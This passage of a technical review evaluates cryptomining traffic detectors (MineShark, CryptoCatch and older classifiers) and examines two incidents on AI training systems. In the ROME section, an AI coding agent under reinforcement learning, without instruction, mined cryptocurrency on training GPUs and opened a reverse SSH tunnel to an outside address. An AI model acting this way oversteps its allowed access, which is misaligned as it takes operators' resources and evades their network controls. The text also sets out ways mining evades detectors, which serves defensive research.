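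During the deployment, MineShark found a mining pool that it would have missed if it had discarded every server that did not respond to a probe. The model first flagged unencrypted mining at one address. MineShark looked up the address's domain, probed other servers under it and found two more pools. Two days later, the model flagged encrypted connections to a new address, which did not respond to the probe because of an error in the probe's own TLS configuration. The address ranked high, so MineShark investigated further and found that it belonged to the same domain. A second round of probes, on ports that the first pool had used, confirmed that the new address was a mining pool.

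About 31% of the confirmed addresses offered mining on more than one port, and 41% belonged to five groups of related domains. By following domains, MineShark compiled a preventive blocklist of pools that nobody on campus had yet contacted. This list was about 69% longer than the list of pools observed in the traffic. Xi and colleagues cite *Under the Dark* as finding that nearly half of pool domains expire within ten days, so such blocklists go out of date quickly.

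### Results on a 10-gigabit link

The 10-gigabit-per-second campus link carried 7 gigabits per second on average, with 3.2 million flows open at once. MineShark ran on one server, using five processor cores and an Nvidia RTX 2060, a consumer graphics card. It examined 99.8% of the traffic and lost the rest during bursts.

In ten months, MineShark found 105 pool addresses before the commercial detection systems on the same network did. The commercial systems shared a blocklist that MineShark couldn't change, so Xi and colleagues measured MineShark's lead as the time between its first detection of an address and the end of connections to that address. The lead averaged five days for unencrypted mining and nineteen for encrypted mining. The commercial systems never caught 13 of the addresses, which stayed active for a median of 26 days and up to 98.

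MineShark detected the pool before the commercial systems did in all 105 cases, but the setup guaranteed this. Once a commercial system blocked a pool, MineShark had no live connection to analyze, so the count includes only pools that the commercial systems had not yet found. The number of pools they found first is unknown, as is the number that every system missed. The result shows that MineShark added to the existing systems' detections, especially for encrypted traffic, but it doesn't measure MineShark's recall.

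VirusTotal, a public service that collects reports on malicious files and addresses, had already linked 28.4% of the addresses to mining when MineShark detected them. It linked another 33.3% later, and had no record of mining at the remaining 38.3% when the researchers submitted their paper.

Encrypted flows made up 17.6% of the mining connections. Certificate names could have identified only about 15% of the encrypted pools, because about 69% used TLS 1.3, which encrypts the certificate, and half of those using the older TLS 1.2 had no identifying keyword in the relevant field. The ranking was more useful. It placed 43 addresses with encrypted mining in the top 4% of the monitoring list on the day they were discovered, and probes then confirmed them.

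Xi and colleagues retrained the model roughly every six weeks, adding newly confirmed mining and harmless traffic that it had misclassified. The 13 July update tripled the number of mining addresses found, but it also raised the share of traffic that triggered an alarm from 0.2% to 2.2%. Nearly all live alarms are false, so the updated model's 0.1% false positive rate in offline tests was a poor guide to how many false alarms it would raise at the gateway.

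### What the graph removed and what the probes confirmed

According to Xi and colleagues, the graph filter cuts daily false alarms from the order of 100,000 to the order of 100. They also describe the reduction as two orders of magnitude and as "over 99.3%", which suggest a smaller effect. A 99.3% cut would leave 700 alarms out of 100,000, or 100 out of about 14,000. The volume of alarms changed during the year, particularly after the July update, which may explain the difference.

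By any of these figures, nearly all of the reduction happens before confirmation by probing. If 100,000 alarms become 100, the graph accounts for 99.9% of the reduction. Part of this comes from a change of unit, because the system starts by counting flows and ends by counting server addresses. If a thousand alarms point to the same website, grouping them leaves one item even without the harmless-visit rule. The published figures don't separate the effect of grouping from that of the rule.

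The probes rule out almost no addresses, because an address that doesn't respond could still be a pool. They serve to identify the pools among the roughly 100 addresses that remain each day. The deployment found 105 pools in 306 days, or about one every three days. If each day's addresses were all new, only about one in 300 would have been a pool. The true share is probably higher, because some addresses must have reappeared, but clearly far too few were pools to justify blocking the whole list without a further check.

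Manual review would be tedious but possible at this volume. At five minutes each, 100 addresses would take one analyst a full working day, while 100,000 separate alarms would take more than 8,000 hours. A cluster operator who adopted only the classifier and the probe would lose the part of MineShark that makes the workload manageable.

### Four older classifiers on the same data

Xi and colleagues tested MineShark's classifier, without the graph or the probes, against four earlier detectors. None of the four depends on reading payloads, but they use different clues.

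CJ-Sniffer, by Feng and colleagues, first discards flows with unsuitable packet sizes and then compares the delays between inbound packets with those of known mining. It uses the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. If F(x) is the share of observed delays up to x seconds, and G(x) is the same share in the reference data, the test takes the largest gap between the two curves,

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|.

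CJ-Sniffer reports mining if D is below a limit that depends on the sample size. With 160 observed delays and a much larger reference sample, the limit is about 0.10. With only 20 delays it rises to 0.27, so CJ-Sniffer mistakes more harmless traffic for mining when the observation is short. Feng and colleagues needed about 160 packets to reach 95% accuracy.

CJ-Sniffer can also try to separate an intruder's mining from a user's own. An intruder's miner usually gets only the computing power that other programs leave unused, so its submissions arrive less steadily. Recall for intruders was 91% when other programs used 40% of the machine's capacity, but only 9% when the machine was otherwise idle.

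MineHunter checks whether packets in a flow tend to arrive soon after each new block appears on the public ledger. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested it for a month at the entrance of a large campus building and measured a precision of 97.0% and a recall of 99.7%.

The other two detectors summarize short runs of packets. The smart-home detector, which Xi and colleagues call IoT-Light, calculates hundreds of statistics from every ten packets and gives them to a support vector machine. Tekiner and colleagues measured its accuracy at 99%. Crypto-Aegis, by Caprolu and colleagues, gives a random forest six values for each packet: its size, the delay before it, and the moving average and spread of both over five packets. It scored 0.96 on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, in its original tests, which used office work, Skype and YouTube as the harmless traffic.

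The comparison uses ordinary mining traffic and several kinds of disguised traffic. Each cell gives recall first and the false positive rate second:

| Test | CJ-Sniffer | MineHunter | IoT-Light | Crypto-Aegis | MineShark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mining | 84.4% / 2.4% | 76.5% / 9.2% | 98.9% / 3.2% | 87.9% / 0.7% | 94.8% / 0.3% |
| Disguised mining, absent from training | 14.8% / 2.4% | 78.8% / 9.2% | 89.7% / 85.2% | 67.0% / 0.7% | 97.3% / 0.3% |
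| Disguised mining, included in training | 40.7% / 1.5% | no training phase | 94.8% / 6.8% | 96.7% / 2.5% | 98.9% / 0.1% |
| A new disguise, absent from training | 38.4% / 1.5% | 78.6% / 3.3% | 92.4% / 94.1% | 98.7% / 2.5% | 98.8% / 0.1% |
| A stronger disguise, absent from training | 33.1% / 1.5% | 75.7% / 3.3% | 45.4% / 87.4% | 89.1% / 2.5% | 90.5% / 0.1% |

MineShark has the lowest false positive rate throughout and the highest recall on all four disguised tests. After training on disguised traffic, Crypto-Aegis comes within about two percentage points of MineShark's recall, but its false positive rate is 2.5%, compared with 0.1% for MineShark. If one flow in 1,300 is mining, as in the Brno data, the third row of the table implies a precision of about 43% for MineShark and 3% for Crypto-Aegis.

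IoT-Light's collapse comes mostly from how its implementation encodes features, rather than from the disguises themselves. The implementation converts feature values into integer codes that depend on the whole test set, so adding new mining samples also changes the codes of the harmless samples. Disguising the mining traffic doesn't alter the harmless traffic, so a detector that judges each flow separately should keep the same false positive rate, as CJ-Sniffer and Crypto-Aegis do. A different encoding might prevent much of the collapse.

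MineHunter is almost unaffected by disguise, because it relies on when packets arrive and ignores their sizes. It is weak at detecting mining with infrequent messages, where packets don't reliably follow new blocks. This may explain why its recall here is far below the 99.7% in its original test.

Xi and colleagues wrote their own versions of CJ-Sniffer and Crypto-Aegis from the published descriptions, and the original developers might have obtained better results. To balance CJ-Sniffer's precision and recall, they used only a fifth of the training samples as its reference data. The test sets also contained equal amounts of mining and harmless traffic, which is very unlike the mix at a gateway. When they added sampled gateway traffic, Crypto-Aegis and IoT-Light raised alarms on more than 30% of it, while MineShark's alarm rate in live use stayed below 3%.

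Speed is another obstacle for the older designs. IoT-Light takes about 100 milliseconds per prediction, and Xi and colleagues estimate that the campus link could generate up to 50,000 inputs a second under IoT-Light's settings. At that rate, one second of traffic would require about 1.4 hours of computation.

### Payload scans, probes to strangers and remaining limits

MineShark's classifier uses only packet sizes and times, but its published results also depend partly on payload inspection. The keyword scan reads up to twenty packets of a suspicious flow. If it finds a match, the system stores 100 raw packets so that the university's security staff can confirm the case by hand. More than 82% of the mining connections were unencrypted, so the scan could read their payloads.

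Xi and colleagues don't report how many pools the scan confirmed without a probe. If the 43 addresses with encrypted mining are all among the 105 pools, the scan could have confirmed at most the other 62 on its own. Without the scan, MineShark would probably still find most of those 62, since unencrypted pools can also respond to probes, but confirmation might take longer. Nobody has measured the effect of removing the scan.

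Plný's ethical question about contacting strangers' servers also applies to MineShark. It probed at most about 100 suspicious addresses a day, which largely resolves the CESNET researchers' objection about scale. Over 306 days, that still allows about 30,000 probes, most of which would have gone to servers unrelated to mining. Xi and colleagues sent the probes from a dedicated machine with a web page giving their contact details, and received no complaints. The university's review board and IT centre had approved the plan. A single request places almost no burden on a server, but few owners would notice one, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence of consent.

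The monitoring also affected the privacy of people on campus. The researchers excluded login traffic and had no access to the gateway's address translation records. They trained the model only on addresses, ports, and packet sizes and times. After six weeks, the system deleted the data it had collected for updates.

Xi and colleagues don't claim that MineShark protects against an attacker who studies the model and shapes traffic to defeat it. They tested it against existing, general-purpose disguises, which they consider more realistic. They suggest running several different models in parallel as a defence, but did not test this. The team released its code and disguised mining data, but other researchers can't directly repeat the gateway results because a confidentiality agreement prevents the team from sharing part of the ordinary campus traffic.

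## CryptoCatch: a sensitive classifier with protocol-specific probes

A team at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and UNSW Sydney published *CryptoCatch* in February 2026. Like MineShark, the detector combines a classifier with a probe, but it has no correlation graph between them to reduce the number of alarms, so the probe must do all the filtering. Because probing takes few resources, the developers set the classifier to raise more false alarms in exchange for missing fewer miners.

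Most of the design predates the 2026 paper. *A Two-Stage Encrypted Cryptomining Traffic Detection Mechanism in Campus Network*, a 2024 conference poster by Shi, Sun and colleagues, had already reported the same number of features, the same headline scores and the same probe success rate. The 2026 paper adds the choice of threshold, a test on campus traffic and speed measurements. The campus test is the most useful addition, because the poster had evaluated the two stages only separately.

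### Ten packets at a time

CryptoCatch cuts each flow into windows of ten consecutive packets and uses only their addresses, ports, protocol, arrival times and lengths. In the developers' tests, windows of 8 to 12 packets worked about equally well. Windows of fewer than five packets were too short to show mining's repetition, and windows of more than 15 obscured its bursts.

Ten packets arrive much sooner than the 50 in each direction that MineShark waits for. The main Monero capture in CryptoCatch's data has 65,152 packets over 1,597 minutes, so if it was a single connection, ten packets took about 15 seconds on average. For Ravencoin, another of the seven currencies in the data, ten packets took about 45 seconds. But a window this short may not include a new job from the pool, which leaves only submissions, confirmations and acknowledgments to judge by.

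A software library called tsfresh turns each window into a long list of statistics. Suppose a window has the message sizes from the MineShark example, in the order 302, 66, 217, 66, 105, 66, 217, 66, 105 and 66 bytes. Four of CryptoCatch's features are:

- *Total length*, here 1,276 bytes.
- *Binned entropy*, which measures how widely the sizes spread. It divides the range from 66 to 302 into ten equal bins, takes the share p of packets in each bin, and adds up −p ln p. Here the result is 1.22. Ten packets of equal size would give 0, and ten packets in ten different bins would give 2.30.
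- *Mass quantile*, the point in the window by which the first 10% of the bytes have arrived. The first packet alone has 24% of the bytes, so the value is 0.1, or one packet out of ten.
- *Largest Langevin fixed point*. The library fits the equation dx/dt = h(x) + noise, where x is the packet length and h is a polynomial, and finds the largest x for which h(x) = 0. This is roughly a length at which the series would stay if there were no noise.

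The fixed point has the highest importance score in the trained classifier, 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, followed by the coefficients of h at 0.77. According to the tsfresh documentation, both features depend heavily on the chosen parameters when the series is short. Ten packets is a very short series, so another team would need the same settings to reproduce the detector.

The classifier is XGBoost, which builds small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and converts their combined output into a score between 0 and 1. With all 231 statistically significant features, it reached 0.99 recall and 0.993 F1 in cross-validation. With only the ten most important features, recall stayed at 0.99 and F1 fell to 0.971, while feature extraction took 64% less time.

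Those figures imply that precision fell from at least 99% to about 95% on data with roughly equal amounts of mining and harmless traffic. That would be a large loss of precision to accept for speed in a detector without a second stage. CryptoCatch can use its probe to filter out the extra false alarms, and the developers used the ten-feature version in their campus test.

### Choosing the threshold with the probe in mind

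The operator of a classifier has to choose a score threshold for raising an alarm. A common choice is the threshold with the best F1. For CryptoCatch that threshold was 0.42, but the developers looked for a more sensitive setting. Among thresholds where F1 was stable and at least 99% of its best value, they looked for the highest recall and arrived at a threshold of 0.20.

The right threshold depends on what each extra alarm costs to check. The developers trained the classifier on balanced data, so its scores greatly overstate the chance of mining on a real network. If the scores are otherwise accurate, a flow with score t has odds of

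t / (1 − t) × (mining flows / harmless flows)

of being mining. In the campus test, 150 flows were mining and 27,924 were not. A flow that scored exactly 0.20 there would have about a one-in-750 chance of being mining, compared with one in 260 for a flow that scored 0.42. Near the lower threshold, the operator would therefore check about 750 flows to find one more miner. At five minutes per flow, an analyst would need more than 60 hours. A probe that gives up after a quarter of a second would need about three minutes.

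The developers' rule doesn't account for this, and the threshold could have been even lower. In cross-validation, precision was 0.93 and F1 was 0.96 at a threshold of 0.05, almost the same as at 0.20. An operator with a reliable probe has little reason to stop at 0.20 unless the extra probes burden the network or the servers that receive them.

### One template for each protocol family

The probe first opens a TCP connection to the suspected address and port. If the server accepts, the probe sends the opening message of each protocol family it supports:

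| Template | Message sent | Reply if accepted | Reply if refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | `mining.subscribe` | Subscriptions to difficulty settings and jobs | Error 20, "Not supported" |
| Monero | `login` with a wallet address | A miner ID and the first job | Error −1, "Invalid address" |
| Ethereum family | `eth_submitLogin` with a wallet address | `true` | Error −1, "Invalid login" |
| Monero in a web browser | A subscription request with a token | Confirmation of the subscription | `noRights` |

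The Ethereum template remains useful for related currencies that can still be mined, such as Ethereum Classic. The browser template runs over WebSocket, a protocol for continuous connections between a web page and a server. The paper lists HTTP and HTTPS for the other three templates. Stratum normally runs directly over TCP or TLS, so these labels probably mean unencrypted and encrypted connections.

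The prober needs neither an account nor a valid wallet address, because an error reply can identify a pool as well as an acceptance can. Pools have a practical reason to send an error, since without one a customer who mistyped a wallet address would not know why mining had failed.

To recognize a pool, CryptoCatch looks for standard fields in the reply, such as `id`, `result` and `error`. These fields come from JSON-RPC, a general format for sending commands between programs that is used by many services unrelated to mining. The JSON-RPC specification (JSON-RPC Working Group, 2010) requires a server to answer every request that has an `id` with the same `id` and either a `result` or an `error`. If the requested command doesn't exist, the server should return error −32601, "Method not found". A detector that checked only for the fields would mistake that reply from an unrelated service for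 a pool's refusal.

AI agents may contact such services, because the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI applications to outside tools and data, requires JSON-RPC for all its messages. The risk of confusion is probably small. Under the protocol's *Streamable HTTP* rules, a server accepts messages only at one specific path, such as `/mcp`, and a probe that knew only the address and port would usually miss it. Still, the harmless traffic in the campus test was web browsing, video and file downloads, so the test provides little evidence about JSON-RPC services.

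The probe could avoid most of this risk by treating "Method not found" as a negative result and requiring content specific to mining. For example, according to the Bitcoin Wiki, a successful reply to `mining.subscribe` includes the first part of the nonce and the length of the rest, which an unrelated service would not normally return. The Bitcoin and Ethereum replies in CryptoCatch's templates also contain both a `result` and an `error` field, one of them often empty, whereas JSON-RPC 2.0 forbids including both.

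### Pools that answer and pools that refuse

The developers tried the probe on 149 addresses of mining services:

- 124 belonged to public pools. The developers took the ten largest pools each for Bitcoin, Monero and the Ethereum family, which together had over 92% of the computing power behind each.
- 16 belonged to proxies. The developers ran most of these themselves, with publicly available software, and found three in browser-mining scripts.
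- 9 belonged to private pools that the developers set up.

The probe received a recognizable reply from 147 of them, or 98.7%. The two that didn't respond were both browser-mining services. They appear to check the token in the opening message and ignore any request whose token isn't registered. The prober would need a separate message with a valid token to confirm each such service.

This result is good evidence for large public pools, which have to answer strangers to gain customers. It is weaker evidence for pools whose operators want to stay hidden, because the developers tested their own proxies and private pools with default settings. The source code of some private pools already lets an owner avoid probes by blocking addresses, or by capping connections at exactly the number of expected miners so that the server turns away anyone else. By default, the block list is empty and the cap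 is high. Someone who runs a proxy for stolen computing time could change both settings in minutes, and lowering the classifier's threshold wouldn't help.

CryptoCatch uses the probe to filter alarms, so a pool that stays silent would drop out unless the operator adds a watchlist like MineShark's.

The time limit could also cause misses. Pools typically replied within 75 to 120 milliseconds, and the probe times out on an unresponsive address after at most 255 milliseconds. An encrypted probe needs about three round trips: one to connect, one to set up TLS and one to send the message and get a reply. If the limit covers all three, a pool with a round-trip time of more than 85 milliseconds would appear unresponsive. A longer limit would have little downside, since probing runs separately and doesn't delay the classifier.

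### The test on 28,074 campus flows

For the combined test, the developers captured six hours of campus traffic at random times over one day. The traffic contained 28,074 encrypted flows, including 150 mining flows. The developers already knew the addresses of all the pools involved, so they could label the mining flows without relying on the detector. This avoids the circular labels of the Brno test.

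With the threshold at 0.20, the classifier flagged 132 of the 150 mining flows and 3.85% of the harmless ones. The false positive rate looks low, but 3.85% of 27,924 is about 1,075 false alarms:

| | Mining flows | Harmless flows | Share that is mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| All encrypted traffic | 150 | 27,924 | 0.5% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 132 | about 1,075 | 11% |
| Confirmed by the probe | 132 | 0 | 100% |

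The probe removed every false alarm and kept every correct one. Mining was fairly common in this sample, at one flow in 187. If it were as rare as in the Brno data, at one in 1,300, the classifier alone would have a precision under 2%, slightly worse than the 3% of the Brno decision tree from 2019. CryptoCatch's classifier is no more usable alone than that decision tree, and nearly all of the precision comes from the probe.

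The probe removed all 1,075 false alarms, but it may still make errors. Even if each alarm were an independent trial, a true error rate as high as 0.3% would produce no errors in a sample this size about one time in twenty. If one flow in 1,300 is mining, that error rate would reduce the final precision to about 86%. The uncertainty is larger in practice because many of the flows probably went to the same popular servers.

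Lowering the classifier's threshold from 0.42 to 0.20 helped surprisingly little, reducing the number of missed mining flows from 20 to 18. Recall at the lower threshold was 88%, compared with 99% in cross-validation. With 150 mining flows, chance alone would explain a difference of about five percentage points, but not eleven. The low scores of the 18 missed flows suggest that they looked quite different from the mining in the training data. Choosing better training data would probably improve recall more than changing the threshold again.

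CryptoCatch's blacklist of confirmed pools might catch some of these missed flows, as the Brno detector's server list does. The test counted the same 132 mining flows before and after probing, so it seems not to have included this effect. In continuous use, recall could exceed 88% for pools with several miners.

The paper also claims that probing cut the false positive rate "from industry averages of around 30% to below 5%". It cites no source for the 30%, and the campus test doesn't support the claim, because the classifier's rate was already below 5% before probing and the probe reduced it to zero. Crypto-Aegis and IoT-Light did exceed 30% on the Zhejiang gateway traffic, but results from two detectors on one network don't establish an industry average.

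The probing load in this test was light. The classifier raised about 1,200 alarms in six hours, or 3.4 a minute. Even if every alarm took seven attempts, run one after another and each lasting the full time limit, the probes would take about 36 minutes in total. The load would be heavier on a larger network. CryptoCatch can process 4,000 flows a second on an ordinary desktop processor, and at that speed the same false positive rate would produce about 154 false alarms a second. The Brno design keeps a list of servers that the probe has already cleared, but the CryptoCatch paper doesn't describe one.

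### Training data and the drop in recall

Cross-validation can give an inflated score if mining and harmless traffic differ in ways unrelated to mining. The developers recorded most of the mining traffic on their own network, using virtual machines. Their harmless traffic came from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)*, which covers five days in July 2017 on a different network. A program generated that traffic by imitating 25 office users who browsed the web, transferred files and sent email. A classifier could therefore score well by learning to distinguish the two networks, or the two periods, without learning much about mining.

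Users of the harmless-traffic dataset and a related one have also reported duplicated packets, inconsistent timestamps and wrong labels, according to the survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025). CryptoCatch groups packets into flows itself, so errors in the dataset's ready-made flow records shouldn't affect it. Duplicated packets and bad timestamps could, because they would change the contents of a ten-packet window.

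None of the modelled users trained an AI model. Their traffic doesn't include downloads of training data from cloud storage, checkpoint uploads or regular progress reports to an outside dashboard. The campus test doesn't appear to include these either, so neither false positive rate applies directly to a training cluster.

The developers used four-fifths of the samples for training and one-fifth for testing, but they don't report whether they kept all windows from one flow on the same side of the split. The harmless data has 803,334 packets in 2,263 flows, which averages about 35 windows per flow. If they split the windows at random, nearly every flow of that length would have windows on both sides. The classifier would then be tested on windows from connections it had already seen in training, with the same message sizes and network delays. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) warns that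 such overlap makes results too optimistic.

The effect can be large. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026) tested a classifier on a public dataset and found that its average F1 score across classes was 0.992 when flows from the same capture could appear in both the training and test sets, but 0.567 when each capture was kept in one set. On a second dataset, a month of traffic from a backbone network, the choice of split made no significant difference. The size of the effect in CryptoCatch's data is therefore uncertain, but those data resemble the first dataset in one respect, since all the mining traffic comes from only ten captures.

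Keeping flows together might not be enough. *Shortcut in Generalization* (2026) points out that dividing by flow removes only some of the overlap between training and test data, because separate flows can still share a machine, a session or a recording environment. This casts particular doubt on CryptoCatch's 99.39% accuracy at naming the currency, because six of the seven currencies have just one capture each, from one pool. A classifier could achieve that score by recognizing the capture instead of the currency, and we can't tell from these data whether it did. A fair test would need at least two pools for each currency, with one reserved for testing.

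In *Cryptomining Traffic Detection via Statistical Filtering and Deep Learning*, Wei, Huang and colleagues did use separate datasets for training and testing. They trained several detectors on four public datasets, including the same harmless traffic from 2017, and tested them on two others. Three standard classifiers missed almost no mining in the training data but missed 17%, 25% and 32% of it in the new data. XGBoost was not among them, but CryptoCatch's fall from 99% to 88% follows the same pattern.

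The test also included MineShark's neural network. When trained on the same public datasets, it missed 54% of the mining windows in one run. With the weights that MineShark's developers had released, it missed only 4.4%. The network's design was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the training data. An operator using CryptoCatch would do well to retrain it on harmless traffic from the network where it will run.

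### A second classifier in place of the probe

Wei and colleagues' detector also has two stages, but the second is another classifier. A fast linear model first discards most of the traffic, and an LSTM then examines the rest. In their test, the linear model passed on 544 of 545 mining windows along with 687 harmless ones, and the LSTM kept 531 of the mining windows and 11 of the harmless ones.

This allows a rough comparison between the two kinds of second stage. The LSTM kept 97.6% of the correct alarms and 1.6% of the false ones, while CryptoCatch's probe kept all of the correct alarms and none of the false ones. If one flow in 1,300 were mining, the detector with the LSTM would have a precision of about 43%, and CryptoCatch would have about 86% even with the pessimistic error rate of 0.3%. But the LSTM contacts no outside server, so it works equally well against a pool that doesn't respond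 to probes. An operator could use both, and send an analyst the few flows that the LSTM classifies as mining but the probe can't confirm.

### Disguised traffic and other stated limits

The CryptoCatch paper acknowledges that padding, proxies, VPN tunnels and imitation of other protocols could all weaken the classifier, but it tests none of them. It considers the threat limited because mainstream mining programs such as XMRig support TLS but have no feature for disguising traffic, and most miners don't need one. That may be true of ordinary miners, but people who mine on stolen machines have more reason to hide, and the paper notes that a few already use private software to do so.

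Wei and colleagues tested a simple disguise for mining traffic. They added an empty packet from the miner every four seconds, padded the miner's packets by four bytes and split the large ones. The share of mining that their LSTM missed rose from 2.4% to 38%, then fell to 0.7% when they removed all empty packets before training and testing. Removing empty packets should also work on encrypted traffic, because an observer can see whether a packet has a payload without being able to read it.

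The same trick would probably work against CryptoCatch's short windows. At the average packet rate of the Ravencoin capture, adding one packet every four seconds would fill more than half of each ten-packet window. Discarding empty packets first would be an obvious precaution, but the classifier would need retraining. In Wei and colleagues' test, this filter made their fast first stage miss 63% of disguised mining, so they recommend applying it only before the LSTM.

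The templates cover only the first version of Stratum, because few pools had adopted Stratum V2. The developers designed the probe so that operators can add templates, but someone has to notice a new protocol and write a template for it. The developers also excluded solo mining, in which a miner works without a pool, because they considered it rarely profitable.

CryptoCatch can't distinguish a researcher studying mining from someone mining for profit. The developers suggest considering how long the mining has lasted and how many devices in the same place use the same pool. On a shared cluster, the scheduler's log would be more direct evidence.

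## Two mining incidents on AI training systems: ROME and SANSAR

Researchers tested the detectors above on university, company and national research networks. Mining has also occurred on AI systems. In one incident, an AI agent mined on the servers that were training it, and the cloud provider's firewall flagged it. In the other, an intruder installed miners on a machine with GPUs and falsified the readings that would have exposed them.

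### How the ROME team traced the alerts to its own agent

ROME is an AI agent that writes and runs code. A group affiliated with Alibaba, the ROCK & ROLL & IFLOW & DT Joint Team, describes it in *Let It Flow* (2025). Part of its training was reinforcement learning, which repeats three stages:

1. *Rollout.* The model issues a command, a sandbox (an isolated environment) runs it and returns the result, and the two continue until the attempt ends.
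2. *Reward.* The system scores the attempt.
3. *Training.* The system adjusts the model towards attempts that scored well.

The model therefore runs real commands on real servers. The sandbox system can handle tens of thousands of environments at once, too many for people to approve each command.

Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers. The alerts covered attempts to probe or reach machines on the internal network and traffic patterns "consistent with cryptomining-related activity". The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident, perhaps a mistake in the outbound traffic rules or a break-in from outside. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs.

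The team then compared the times of the alerts with its system telemetry and reinforcement learning records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes, or attempts at a task, in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The logs of those episodes showed that the agent had initiated the steps that caused the traffic. The task prompts included no instructions to do this, and the tasks didn't require it.

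The strength of a match in time between alerts and code execution depends on how finely the operator can trace the traffic. Suppose each sandbox runs code 20% of the time. If an intruder's traffic had nothing to do with the agent, ten separate alerts would all coincide with code running in one particular sandbox about once in ten million times. But if fifty sandboxes share a server, at least one of them is running code more than 99.99% of the time, so a match with any of them is worthless as evidence. The ROME team had better evidence than timing because it found the corresponding commands in the logs.

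The agent used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, and it opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. SSH is a protocol for controlling a remote machine over an encrypted connection. Firewalls usually block unexpected connections from outside but allow many that start inside. With a reverse tunnel, the inside machine makes the connection, and the outside machine can then use it to reach back in.

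### What the ROME account leaves open

The team's account of the incident doesn't identify the pool, the currency or the mining program. It also omits packet sizes and timings, how long the mining lasted, and how many episodes involved it.

For detection, the most important detail missing from ROME is the rule that triggered the firewall. "Traffic patterns" could cover at least three methods. The firewall may have recognized the address or domain of a known pool, found readable Stratum messages in unencrypted traffic, or classified the flow by its size and timing. Only the last would resemble the detectors discussed so far, so ROME is not evidence that a classifier can find encrypted mining on a training cluster. It also provides no false positive rate, and no recall, since nobody knows how many mining episodes passed without an alert.

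The cause is also less certain than the team's wording suggests. *Let It Flow* calls the behavior an instrumental side effect of reinforcement learning, meaning that it arose as a step towards some other goal. It's hard to see what goal mining would serve, because the coding tasks use software tests to judge success and mined coins don't help code pass a test. The agent may instead have run a downloaded program that contained a miner. The team's programming tasks draw on more than 20,000 code repositories, and the team later included malicious files and vulnerable dependencies among the dangers it simulated. The account doesn't reproduce the commands, so outside readers can't tell which explanation is right.

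An infected package and a learned habit might produce identical traffic, but an operator can delete the package, whereas correcting the habit requires changes to the model. The team chose to change the model. It built tasks with hidden security traps and added example solutions that avoid the traps to the later training data. It doesn't report whether this stopped the mining.

Whatever the cause was, the first warning came from network security equipment, not from the training curves, which track the model's progress. Mining could plausibly go unnoticed in the curves during this kind of training, because many GPUs sit partly idle while the last few slow attempts finish, and a miner could use the gaps. The alert didn't identify who was responsible. The team needed its own logs for that, and at first suspected the wrong culprit.

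### What a classifier and a probe could have found in ROME's case

Whether a classifier detected the mining would probably have depended on how long the connection lasted. According to *Let It Flow*, the rollout stage can last hundreds of seconds. If a miner stopped when its sandbox closed, its connection might have lasted only a few minutes, compared with an average of 1.9 hours at the Zhejiang gateway.

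Take a connection of five minutes. The Monero miner that Caprolu and colleagues measured would send about 24 packets in that time. MineShark's classifier needs 50 packets in one direction, so it would never produce a score. CryptoCatch needs only ten packets in total. At the rates in its training data, five minutes would fill about twenty windows for Monero and six for Ravencoin. (A GPU miner could send more often, depending on the difficulty that the pool sets.)

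MineShark could also miss mining in slightly longer sessions. At the same slow rate, a 15-minute connection fills one window. MineShark would count that connection as a harmless visit, and its filter could dismiss a pool that received only such visits. To adapt MineShark to short agent sessions, an operator would have to change that rule or combine the windows from successive sessions with the same server.

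Active probing has an advantage with short sessions because the mining pool stays online after the sandbox closes. If ROME's miner connected directly to a large public pool, a probe sent an hour later would very likely have received a mining job or an error message. All 124 public pool addresses in the CryptoCatch test gave a recognizable reply.

If the mining traffic went through the SSH tunnel, however, a sensor at the gateway would have detected only a single SSH connection, and a probe to the other end would have received only a standard SSH greeting. The team doesn't say that the tunnel carried mining traffic. The firewall's alerts suggest that at least some of the mining traffic left the network in a recognizable form, although the tunnel could have hidden more of it.

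### SANSAR: miners behind false GPU readings

SANSAR is a mining toolkit for Linux that the security company Elastic observed in late October 2026. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) describes Elastic's findings. The intruder came in through Ray, software that distributes AI jobs over many machines. The Ray service was reachable from outside, and submitting a job to Ray means running code on its machines. The attack went roughly as follows:

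1. The attacker submitted jobs that listed the machine's GPUs and sent the inventory to an outside server.
2. A further job opened a remote command line, and the attacker added a login key to keep access.
3. After obtaining full administrator rights, the attacker installed a rootkit, which hides chosen processes, files and network connections from programs on the same machine. It could load again at each restart.
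4. SANSAR, the control program, managed two widely available miners: XMRig for the CPU and SRBMiner-MULTI for the GPU.

Monitoring programs normally read the GPU through NVML, Nvidia's management library. The attacker also replaced part of this path with a modified version that reported 0% utilization, a random temperature between 36 and 46 degrees Celsius, and a random power draw between 100 and 200 watts. Any detector that depends on GPU readings from inside the machine would have received these values.

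The false readings are most convincing on an idle machine. An operator expects 0% utilization on a node when the scheduler has assigned it no job. If the node is supposed to be training a model, 0% is alarming because the training job should be using the GPU. An operator can also compare the readings with a power meter outside the machine's operating system, which the modified library can't change. If eight GPUs each drew 600 watts but reported an average of 150, 3.6 kilowatts would be unexplained.

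The ROME team solved its case by checking network alerts against system telemetry, a method that SANSAR would have undermined. On a machine with SANSAR, local telemetry would have shown an idle GPU and no suspicious process at the time of each alert. An operator who used telemetry as the second stage of a detector might therefore have dismissed correct alerts as false alarms.

A sensor at the gateway doesn't have this weakness. The rootkit can hide a connection from local tools, but the packets still have to cross the network, where separate equipment can count them. This is the best argument from SANSAR for traffic-based detection on AI clusters.

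If the two miners connected directly to their pools, their traffic should have been fairly easy to classify, since at least XMRig doesn't disguise its traffic. The miners could run for days, unlike an agent's miner in a short-lived sandbox. Even at the slow packet rate of Caprolu and colleagues' Monero miner, one connection would fill about 137 of MineShark's windows a day. Because the CPU and GPU had separate mining programs, a single machine might also have held two long connections at once, perhaps for different currencies.

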